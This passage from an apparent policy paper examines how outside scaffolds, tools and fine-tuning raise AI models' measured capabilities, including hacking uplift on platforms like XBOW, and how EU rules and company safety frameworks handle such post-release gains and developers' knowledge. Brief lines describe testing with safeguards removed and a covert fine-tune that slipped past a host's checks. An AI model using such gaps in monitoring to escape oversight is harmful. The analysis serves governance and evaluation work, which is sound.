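If outsiders add little capability beyond what the developer has already measured, a model's regulatory status would seldom need to change, and lawmakers could choose the simplest rule. But regulators will repeatedly have to decide whether a model's status should change if outsiders often add as much as the framework added to M. Researchers have tried to measure these gains, mostly by running one model in several scaffolds or by comparing a model before and after extra training.

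The size of a gain depends on the starting point. Suppose M scores 10% with no scaffold, 31% with its developer's scaffold and 58% with the outside framework. The framework adds 48 points to the bare model's score but only 27 to the score with the developer's scaffold. The 27-point gain is the one that bears on M's status, because the developer could have reported the other 21 points at release. Some published comparisons start from a bare or weakly equipped model, so they overstate what outsiders would add to a well-tested one.

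### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a coding test are hard to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an addition. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p alone and a higher p* with the addition. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute that a model of the same family would need to score p* without the addition.

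Davidson and colleagues estimated this gain for techniques that other researchers had published by 2023. It was above 5 for most of them and above 20 for many.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
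| Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Above 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold with memory and several copies of the model (LATS) | Above 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
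| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Same |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could estimate only a minimum gain. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, outscored GPT-3, which they estimate took 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer's gain is therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, and could be much larger. They put little confidence in any single estimate and more in the general pattern. Their cost estimates leave out staff time, a large part of what a scaffold costs.

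A fivefold gain would make M perform like a model trained with 5 × 6×10^24 = 3×10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's threshold, but the training compute that counts legally would stay at 6×10^24 FLOP. A gain of about 17-fold would make M perform like a model at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and its legal position there would not change either.

This comparison makes M look stronger than it is. A company that trained a model with 3×10^25 FLOP would also put a scaffold around it, and that model might gain fivefold too. M would also match the larger model only on the tasks that the addition helps. Davidson and colleagues note that additions often help in only one field, whereas more training compute tends to improve performance broadly. In their most extreme case, training on human feedback improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would, but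 gave no gain on many other language tests. A framework that gave M a fivefold gain in hacking could leave its knowledge of chemistry unchanged.

A measure of what outsiders add should also start from the developer's own scaffold rather than the bare model. If that scaffold multiplies the bare model's capability by five and the outside framework multiplies it by ten, outsiders have added a factor of two.

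### One model in several scaffolds

More recently, researchers have held the model fixed and changed only the software around it. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did this with five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran each model three times on 139 questions in three scaffolds. The first was a plain loop in which the model acted, saw the result and acted again. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before it could use any tools, and then a fresh copy of the model carried out the plan.

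On the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. A software fault spoiled many of the Anthropic models' runs in the two more elaborate scaffolds. When Starace excluded those runs, Sonnet's gap grew to 22 points and Opus's to 28.

These numbers tend to overstate what outsiders add. The gap is the highest score minus the lowest, so it can't be negative, and chance alone would produce some difference. Treating it as what outsiders add also assumes that the developer was unlucky enough to test its model with the worst of the three scaffolds. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. The plain loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so part of the gap may come from the tool.

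Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of leading models, found gaps of a similar size in coding. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Epoch AI found that no other choice affected the results as much, and that the effect was larger for weaker models. In February 2026 it overhauled its own scaffold, test environments and token limits, after which models scored significantly higher, according to the changelog in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Because all three changed together, the scaffold's share of the improvement is unknown, but the earlier scores had clearly been too low.

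Other comparisons found almost no difference. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, roughly the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it can complete half the time. METR uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct, which is a plain loop, and Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions at each step and rate them. Many people suspected that these scaffolds led METR to underestimate models, because commercial coding products have had far more engineering and their makers tune them to their own models.

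METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe. METR randomly resampled the data many times to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamplings, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Raising Opus's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens hardly changed the result.

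METR's researcher urges caution about this finding because people mostly use the commercial products interactively and check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex addressed a user who wasn't there. The researcher also thought that small changes to the commercial scaffolds, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might improve results moderately. Even so, the comparison is some evidence against the view that elaborate engineering reliably brings out hidden ability.

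In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 coding tasks. They found that pass rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found larger cost differences in a public leaderboard that tests 18 models on coding, web browsing and scientific work. In the strongest cases, replacing a general scaffold with one built for the test gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They compare this with two years of ordinary price falls. But the same switch made some models worse. On GAIA, one scaffold improved several models and hurt others, while on a test of scientific programming, one scaffold helped nearly all of them. Most of their comparisons use one general scaffold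 as the baseline, and they warn that a weaker baseline would have made the others look far better.

A hundredfold saving matters to a regulator even if accuracy doesn't change. If an official test allows $10 per task, a model that needs $200 to solve a task in one scaffold will fail, but it will pass in another scaffold that solves the task for $2. The saving also lets an attacker try a hundred targets on a budget that used to cover one.

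Scaffolds may also change which models lead, which matters because the EU's definition compares models with one another. Gundlach and colleagues found that most tests ranked models quite differently depending on the scaffold. Starace cites a larger evaluation, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which scores shifted but the ranking of the models stayed stable. If that result holds more widely, a new scaffold will seldom lift a model into a class defined by comparison.

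M's gain of 27 points would be near the top of this range. It is close to the 28 points that Starace found for Opus. Starace also cites an older gain of similar size, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Gains of 5 to 15 points are more common. A gain of 10 points would take M from 31% to 41%, still below the hypothetical 50% line. If the line is fixed, a 10-point gain changes the status only of models that scored at least 40% at release, so most models far below the line would stay outside the class.

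### Outside firms that got more than the developer

These comparisons mostly use public scaffolds. A firm with a commercial reason to get the most out of a model may do better. The startup Poetiq builds software around other companies' models. Its system proposes and evaluates solutions in a loop, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. In late 2025, Poetiq applied the system to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that measures reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

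TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq, an outside firm, built a system on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that scored 54% on ARC Prize's test at $30.57 per puzzle. Google's own most intensive product, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had held the previous best score of 45%, at $77.16 per puzzle. ARC Prize verified Poetiq's result. It also lists the best ordinary commercial model at the time, Opus 4.5, at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. Poetiq's system cost about 14 times as much to run as Opus 4.5, so part of its advantage came from using much more computation. Neither comparison measures the gain over Gemini 3 Pro alone.

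A second case concerns hacking, which is closer to what regulators worry about. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its tests found the model about as good at hacking as an older model, o3. GPT-5 could not solve any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, then put GPT-5 into its own platform, which has specialised tools, teams of agents and a central coordinator. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025), the company's report, says the platform's pass rate on an internal test rose from 55% to 79%. It also says that in a timed run against live systems, the platform broke into nearly twice as many targets as before.

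The 55% figure is for older models on the same platform. XBOW therefore measured how much better GPT-5 was than its predecessors when all of them had a strong scaffold, not how much the scaffold added to GPT-5. OpenAI's tests showed GPT-5 and o3 as roughly equal, but XBOW got little out of o3 and a great deal out of GPT-5, a difference that a regulator relying on OpenAI's scores alone would have missed. OpenAI had warned that its results were probably "lower bounds" and that more scaffolding could raise them substantially.

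XBOW sells the platform it was praising. Irregular, a security firm that evaluated GPT-5 with OpenAI, concluded more modestly that the model was smarter than earlier ones but not yet a dependable tool for attackers. Both judgments can be right, because GPT-5 could fall short in Irregular's tests and still do well inside a platform that makes up for its weaknesses.

Scaffolding may also help a smaller model catch up with a larger one. The short post *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well at finding software flaws but needed more scaffolding from the person prompting it. If the prompter had already narrowed the problem down, the result is weaker evidence of the model's own ability.

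### Fine-tuning and extra computation on open-weight models

Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% of the original training compute, and Davidson and colleagues found cases below 0.01%. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. At that price, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, amounts a small company or a university group could afford. The firm that fine-tuned M used 0.5%, which is within the usual range.

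OpenAI's specialised security models give a more current idea of what narrow training can add. According to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5-Cyber beat the general GPT-5.5 on three security tests, by 85.6% to 81.8%, 69.8% to 63.1% and 39.5% to 25.95%. The largest of these gains is a little over half of the 23 points that the fine-tune added to M. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a later security model trained to do better on specialised tasks and to refuse fewer requests. If GPT-5.5-Cyber also refuses less often, part of its gain may come from greater willingness to answer. A careful tester would already have accounted for that part by testing the general model with its refusals removed.

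OpenAI did this fine-tuning itself, with its own data, staff and computing power, and the scores do not show how much training the specialised models took. The scores are better evidence of what fine-tuning can achieve than of what an outsider would achieve with a downloaded model.

Outsiders who work on open-weight models also start with weaker models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models. The gap was narrower in its later tests, though AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps in hacking ability. An added scaffold or tool has to provide several months' worth of progress to bring an open-weight model level with the leading models, which can use scaffolds and tools too.

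Extra computation can close some of the gap between weaker and stronger models. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model of about four billion parameters, perform about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini by reasoning for longer and combining its attempts. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which outscored the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Anyone who downloads these models and can pay for the computation can do the same.

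### Whether the gains last

Poetiq announced its first results on 20 November 2025, and its lead lasted only a few weeks. In December OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists its scores on the same puzzles as 52.9% for the standard reasoning version and 54.2% for the more expensive Pro version. The previous model, GPT-5.1, had scored 17.6%. GPT-5.2 had matched what Poetiq's specialised system got from a rival developer's best model a few weeks earlier. By September 2026 the test had a successor, ARC-AGI-3, and Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model scored 99.9% on it.

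Developers can absorb techniques that outsiders invent. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a ninefold or greater gain in 2023, but developers now train their models to do this unprompted. When Epoch AI varied the instructions and settings for an open-weight reasoning model on a set of hard science questions, the score ranged only from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for a test of that size. Latent.Space, a newsletter whose writers had early access to GPT-6 Astra, describes the model directing and evaluating its own subagents, which scaffolds used to do.

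Software written for an older model can even make a newer one perform worse. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to review their accumulated instructions so that these do not bloat the model's context. In XBOW's platform, the first reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones because they theorised about a target before looking at it.

Starace predicted before running the tests that the strongest models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions. OpenAI's and Google's models did not show the same advantage, so the maker mattered more than the model's capability. Gundlach and colleagues consider the possibility that future models will build whatever tools they need, but they expect scaffolds to stay as important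 or become more so. They note that a company such as Anthropic can train its models inside its own scaffold and improve the two together, which outsiders can't easily copy. If that becomes common, the developer's own tests will come closer to measuring the most the model can do, and outsiders will add less.

A new model can also use the old scaffold. XBOW's platform improved from 55% to 79% because the company put a better model into it. The gain from a scaffold can seem to vanish when a new model alone matches the old model with its scaffold, but it may return once someone gives the new model a suitable scaffold.

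When a newer model outscores M and its framework, M's 58% stands out less, but people can still download M and get 58%. A gain can therefore count for less under the EU's relative test and still count in full under a fixed threshold.

### Whether the base model sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues anticipate the objection that the base model is still the main limit on what a system can do. The strongest evidence for this objection comes from tests of hacking ability, where new models have raised scores more than most scaffolds have. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That rise, from 15% to 38%, is about as large as the gap between Starace's best and worst scaffolds for a single model.

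The UK's AISI found a starker difference. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not name the scaffold the models ran in. If all three used the same one, the difference came entirely from the models. A test of this kind can't show whether a better scaffold would have let GPT-5.6 Sol break in.

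Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. After they controlled for price and for differences between tests, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in their scores than the choice of model did. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because better models often cost more to run, so controlling for price may remove part of what the model contributes.

The objection is also slightly off the question regulators face, because scaffolds matter to regulatory status only for models that start outside the class. For these models, GPT-6 Astra's large improvement over its predecessor is beside the point. Regulators need to know whether a scaffold can bring a model like M up to a level that lawmakers consider dangerous. If the threshold is fixed, each new generation of smaller models starts closer to it, so a modest gain from scaffolds can push more of them over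 it.

### Measurements of the dangers that the laws name

The laws address catastrophes such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons. GAIA measures how well an assistant answers everyday research questions, SWE-bench Verified measures how well it repairs software, and ARC-AGI-2 measures how well it solves puzzles. None of the scaffold comparisons above covers biological or chemical weapons. In the hacking tests, the testers changed the model and, as far as the published figures show, either kept the scaffold the same or did not specify it. Davidson and colleagues mention an experiment that connected a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals, but they did not estimate how much capability this added.

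How much a scaffold helps a model in one field is a poor guide to how much it will help in another. Tools that run a program and report errors help with long coding tasks because the agent can immediately check whether its code works. Someone trying to make a pathogen gets no such quick feedback, so a loop of trying and checking may help much less. By contrast, a tool that gave access to rare technical knowledge might add little to coding and a lot to biology.

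Even the coding results are weaker evidence than they appear. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that all the leading models it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, and that models with this exposure were more likely to succeed. A scaffold's apparent gain on that test may partly come from helping a model use what it remembers. Gundlach and colleagues also worry that developers may tune a scaffold so closely to one test that it works less well elsewhere.

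Starace cites a study of six leading models with 62,808 test runs, which found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. The study looked at how safely models behave, so it does not settle how much more harm a scaffold would help a determined user do.

Laboratory tests can also overstate the capability an attacker would get. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its December tests, so its results do not describe the versions the public can use. An attacker using a scaffold with a hosted model would have to get past those safeguards on every request. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so testing without them is more realistic for downloaded copies of M.

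## What a developer can find out and should be held to know

A developer can respond to an outsider's addition only if it learns about it, and some additions never become public. Any rule that ties duties to a model's new capability must therefore specify what the developer has to watch for, and whether the duties begin when the capability appears, when the developer learns of it, or when a careful developer would have learned of it.

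### What hosts and publishers of weights can see

The developer of a hosted model receives every request that customers send. A request usually includes the instructions and tool descriptions that the customer's software adds, and the developer can measure how much computation each account uses. But the scaffold runs on the customer's machines, so the developer does not see its code, the other models it calls, or what the customer does with the answers. If the outside framework sends M a file to check for flaws, M's developer sees the file and M's reply, but not whether the attack that followed succeeded.

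A host can recognise some frameworks by the standard wording in their prompts, but customers can change that wording, spread a task across several providers, or negotiate contracts under which the host deletes their data. Traffic shows how people use a model but doesn't show how well it scores on a test. OpenAI presumably saw the requests that XBOW's platform sent to GPT-5, but the 79% pass rate came from XBOW's internal test, and XBOW decided when to publish it.

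Fine-tuning through the host's own service is easier to monitor, because the training data and the new weights stay on the host's servers. The host can test each custom version before the customer uses it. These checks can still fail, as the covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 showed.

A developer that publishes open weights receives no requests from the model's users. It can count downloads from sites that report them and read what other people publish, such as papers, leaderboards, code and modified copies of the model. If a cloud company offers the weights as a service, only that company sees the traffic. M's developer could find the outside framework with a web search, because the group published its result. It would probably never learn of the fine-tune if the other firm sold it privately to a few clients.

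### What the EU's code makes providers watch

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by independent experts, has a safety and security chapter for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but the commitments cover a model's whole life, including after release.

Suppose another developer trained a model, L, with 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the systemic-risk class. L scores the same as M on the hacking test, with 31% in its developer's scaffold and 58% in the outside framework.

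L's developer has to consider outsiders' work before release. Under recital (b), its assessment should cover the software others may integrate L into and the computing power available when L runs, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them. Its testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about and test L in the ways people are likely to use it. Those include the ways people already use similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out the same use of L. If the developer knew when L came out that people were already running other models in the outside framework, it would probably have to test L in the framework too.

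The developer then has to judge whether L's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for later improvements and for abilities that its tests missed. The Code does not specify the size of the margin. Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to list the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. For example, L's developer might write that the risks are acceptable as long as no public framework takes L above 45% on the hacking test.

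After release, Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies in advance. These can be based on time, training compute, who has access, the compute used to answer, or "affordances", which include the tools a model can use. L's developer could retest every three months and whenever it gives customers a new tool. It could instead choose only triggers that depend on its own decisions, but it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

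Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring, requires the developer to gather information about the model's capabilities and effects and to consider a list of possible methods. The list includes user feedback, reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, public leaderboards and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. The method directly relevant to scaffolds is watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use. Because the listed methods are only examples, a developer that never searched a repository could still argue that its other methods were enough.

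The same measure requires the developer to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must not retaliate against them for what they publish and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This access is probably the Code's best way to find hidden ability, since an evaluator can use a scaffold that the developer does not have. The access duty does not apply to models that the developer has shown to be about as safe as one it has already assessed.

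### When an outside gain reopens the assessment

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its report on a model if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. The European Commission's Code lists examples:

- one of the developer's own listed conditions has come true;
- the model's capabilities have changed materially, for example through additional tools or more computation per answer;
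- people's use of the model, or the products that contain it, have changed materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- better test methods have appeared, or other developments suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

The Code's glossary defines use to cover use by the signatory "or other actors", so an outsider's framework can count. For L, the published 58% would meet the developer's own 45% condition and would suggest that the original test was too weak. The developer would have to repeat the full assessment and give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it.

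If L's developer built the framework itself, it would have to finish the new assessment before releasing the framework, but if an outsider built it, the developer would have "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware. A signatory must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed.

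Other duties depend on what the developer actually knows. Measure 10.1 requires a description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware", so the developer of L does not have to question all its customers about their software. Deadlines for reporting incidents also run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

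An outside scaffold can affect the assessments of several models. A developer may do less work on a new model if it can show that the model is about as safe as a "safe reference model" that has already passed. If a scaffold gives the developer reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, that model can no longer serve as a reference. For every model that relied on it, the developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

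### Models below the line

None of this applies to M, because Recital (b) limits the chapter to providers of systemic-risk models and M, trained with 6×10^24 FLOP, is not one. M and L are equally good at hacking, and the same framework improves both. Yet L's developer must monitor, retest and report, while M's developer has to track only M's training compute. The framework does not change that figure, so M could become much more capable without anyone having a duty to notice.

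Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition of having high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. Once the model meets the condition, the two weeks run even if the provider does not know, so the provider's knowledge matters only before then.

This works for training compute because a developer knows how much it is using. It would work badly for capability gained from outsiders. Suppose the Commission adopted a rule that a score of 50% on the hacking test showed high-impact capabilities, and counted scores obtained with outside frameworks. M would meet the condition on the day the framework made 58% possible, and the deadline would pass 14 days later. M's developer might not have heard of the framework by then. Even if it had, it would have to notify the Commission before it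 could check the result properly, because the Code treats at least 20 business days, about four weeks, as an appropriate time for most serious evaluations.

A literal reading of the duty would make the developer liable for something it could not know. The European Commission avoids this problem by reading the duty narrowly. Its guidelines currently require notice only when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or when a model that already has high-impact capabilities is modified using more than a third of its original compute. This will change only if the Commission adds benchmarks or indicators through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until then, M's developer does not have to give notice, even if it has run the framework itself and knows that M scores 58%.

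The guidelines do require one group of developers outside the class to watch for changes. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the class, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Suppose L's developer had won this exemption by showing weak test scores. The Commission advises providers to include benchmark results and expected tool use in their arguments, so a framework that raised L from 31% to 58% could well count as such a change. L's developer would then have to notify the Commission, but M's developer would not, because M never needed an exemption.

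### When companies test again

Large developers also have their own safety frameworks, which set out when they assess a model. These can go further than the law, but they mainly cover the developer's own releases.

| Developer | Regular assessment | What prompts a further one | Treatment of outside scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months on all public models | Releasing a significantly more capable model, or finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | The next Risk Report could cover them |
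| Google DeepMind | Before the first external release of a new frontier model | A later version with material gains that could undermine the earlier case for release | Tests include scaffolds that people are likely to build |
| OpenAI | Before release | Assessment may continue after release, using monitoring and other sources | One-time tests count only as a lower bound on capability |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the only one of the three that sets a schedule for assessing models already on the market. Each Risk Report covers every public model as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A framework released the day after that date might not be considered until the next report, up to about seven months later. The policy's off-cycle analyses would not shorten the wait, because Anthropic does them when it deploys a stronger model, not when an outsider improves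 an old one. Anthropic previously repeated its evaluations at fixed intervals, which it lengthened from three months to six in October 2024 to avoid rushed elicitation. It also admitted that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting, so a short interval guarantees little if the testing is poor.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies more on anticipation, using scaffolds and extra computation in its tests to assess the systems that people will probably build with a model. It also sets alert thresholds, which should warn the company before a model reaches a dangerous level between assessments. Google DeepMind accepts that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does, and says that its evaluations should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect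 any other group to try significantly harder than it does. The framework's reassessment rule concerns later versions of a model, so new software around an unchanged version would not trigger it. Outside evaluations and post-market monitoring can still inform the company's analysis.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU's Code and California's law, treats a one-time test as a lower bound because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. The framework says risk assessment "may" take place after deployment, and that passage sets no interval. OpenAI's separate, older Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it could cover a model like M. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes two kinds of test under that policy: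 automated tests that take little effort to run, and more thorough tests that are run less often. The automated tests are the natural choice for checking an old model against a new scaffold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the policy, so it may change soon.

These documents cover only part of what the companies must do. Anthropic describes its legal compliance in separate documents, and any signatory of the Code must follow Measure 7.6 whatever its own policy contains. The policies matter more for models that no law covers, but the developers of such models often have no policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only twelve developers that had published one.

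### Four standards of knowledge

Lawmakers who want M's developer to respond to gains from third-party scaffolds and tools could choose among several standards of knowledge, which differ in how much the developer must know before its duties begin.

Suppose a capability rule with a 50% threshold applies to M. The group publishes its framework and the 58% score on day 0. A careful developer that searched public code and papers once a month would find both by day 30. On day 45, a customer emails M's developer a link to the result. The developer runs its own test and confirms the score on day 90. The other firm sells its fine-tune privately and publishes nothing.

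| Standard | When duties begin for the framework | When duties begin for the private fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Day 90, or earlier if the developer believed the email | Never |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Day 45 | Never, unless someone reports it |
| Should have known | Day 30 | Probably never |
| No knowledge needed | Day 0 | The day the firm finishes it, if the original developer answers for fine-tunes |

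**Actual knowledge** is the easiest standard for a developer to meet. A developer is not responsible for anything it had not heard of, which suits a small company with no monitoring staff. But the developer's duties begin on day 90 only because it ran the test. If it had ignored the email, it could have claimed that it never knew whether the score was real. The standard rewards developers for not testing and for keeping doubts out of writing, and a regulator would need internal messages to prove a breach. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this problem. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That doctrine might cover a developer that told its staff not to open the email, but it would not cover one that never searched.

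**Reasonable grounds to believe** depends on whether a sensible person with the facts the developer already has would believe that the model had crossed the threshold. M's developer could no longer ignore the customer's email, although it could argue that one unconfirmed score was too little to go on. A developer still benefits from ignorance at an earlier stage, because with no reporting channel and no one reading the forums it will have fewer facts, and so fewer grounds.

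The Code deals with this by combining the standard with the monitoring duty in Measure 3.5. If L's developer did no monitoring, it would breach its commitments whether or not a search would have found anything, so the AI Office would not have to prove what the developer would have found. A monitoring duty can also be lighter for small companies, which may ask the AI Office for help with it.

A **should have known** standard also covers facts that the developer lacks but would have found with reasonable care. M's developer would be responsible from day 30, even if it had not searched and nobody had written to it. This removes most of the advantage of not looking, and the developer's safest course is to search regularly and keep records. It is hard to decide how much searching is reasonable. Suppose one run of the hacking test costs $2,000, and the developer tries ten new frameworks a month.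 That comes to $240,000 a year for one model and one danger. A company that spends hundreds of millions on AI could afford it, but a university group that had released a model might not. Hindsight may also distort the judgment, because after a serious attack the repository that mattered will look easy to find, though it was one of thousands on the day it appeared.

**No knowledge needed** means that the duties begin when the capability exists, so the developer gains nothing by avoiding information. Before release, it has a strong reason to test with the best scaffolds, leave a wide margin and consider carefully whether to publish the weights. After release, the developer sometimes cannot comply. M's developer cannot assess a private fine-tune it has never heard of, and penalizing it for that would not make anyone safer. The standard makes more sense for compensation than for duties such as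 testing, because a court can order a company to pay for harm it could not have discovered, but the company cannot test a model it does not know about.

For duties to assess and report, the best of these is probably reasonable grounds combined with a modest duty to look. M's developer would have to check public sources at set intervals, give outsiders a way to contact it, and act on credible results. It would not have to search for private work. The main objection is that this would put a new burden on every developer below the line, though most of their models are harmless. A legislature could limit the duty to models close to the line, for example those with at least half the threshold's training compute or a score within 20 points of a capability limit. M would meet both tests, with 60% of the EU's compute threshold and a release score 19 points below the capability limit.

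### Two American comparisons

American law on medicines separates what a company knows from the status of its product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses, and a company that intends a new use generally needs a new approval. FDA regulations used to require a manufacturer to supply labelling for another use if it knew, or had notice, that people would use its product that way. The FDA deleted that requirement in 2021, and under the new rule it does not regard a firm as intending an unapproved use solely because the firm knows that health care providers are prescribing or using an approved product that way. Other evidence, such as the firm's own promotion, can still show intent.

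Under a similar rule for AI, M's developer could read about the framework, and even test M with it, without changing M's status, so it would have one less reason to avoid looking. But a drug company must report serious harmful reactions, including those from unapproved uses, so its knowledge still has consequences. The FDA has also reviewed the drug for at least one use, and a doctor decides whether to prescribe it for another. M has passed no such review, and nobody decides whether a downloaded copy is suitable for a particular user. The comparison therefore supports separating status from knowledge only if the developer keeps some duty to monitor and report.

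*Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) concerned the dangers of adding a part to another company's product. Manufacturers had supplied the US Navy with equipment, such as pumps and turbines, that needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work. They delivered much of it without the asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two sailors developed cancer, and their families sued the manufacturers for failing to warn of the dangers of asbestos. The manufacturers argued that they were not responsible for parts they had not supplied.

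The US Supreme Court rejected that defence, but it also declined to make manufacturers warn of every danger they could foresee, because many products work with countless others and such a general duty would be too broad. It held that under maritime law a manufacturer must warn when its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to think that users will realise this. A product can require a part because the manufacturer directs users to add it, or because the product would be useless without it. Three justices dissented and would have left the duty with whoever made the dangerous part.

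M's weights can run in a simple chat program, so M does not require the outside framework, and under this test its developer would have no duty to warn about it. That could change if the developer's own instructions told users to install the framework. The case concerns warnings in maritime lawsuits, not regulatory status, but it offers a way to limit a knowledge standard. A developer would be responsible only for additions that its model needs or that the developer recommends, and only if it has reason to know of the danger. This limit would exclude many of the scaffolds that matter most here, because they are optional.

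### A regulator's notice as the trigger

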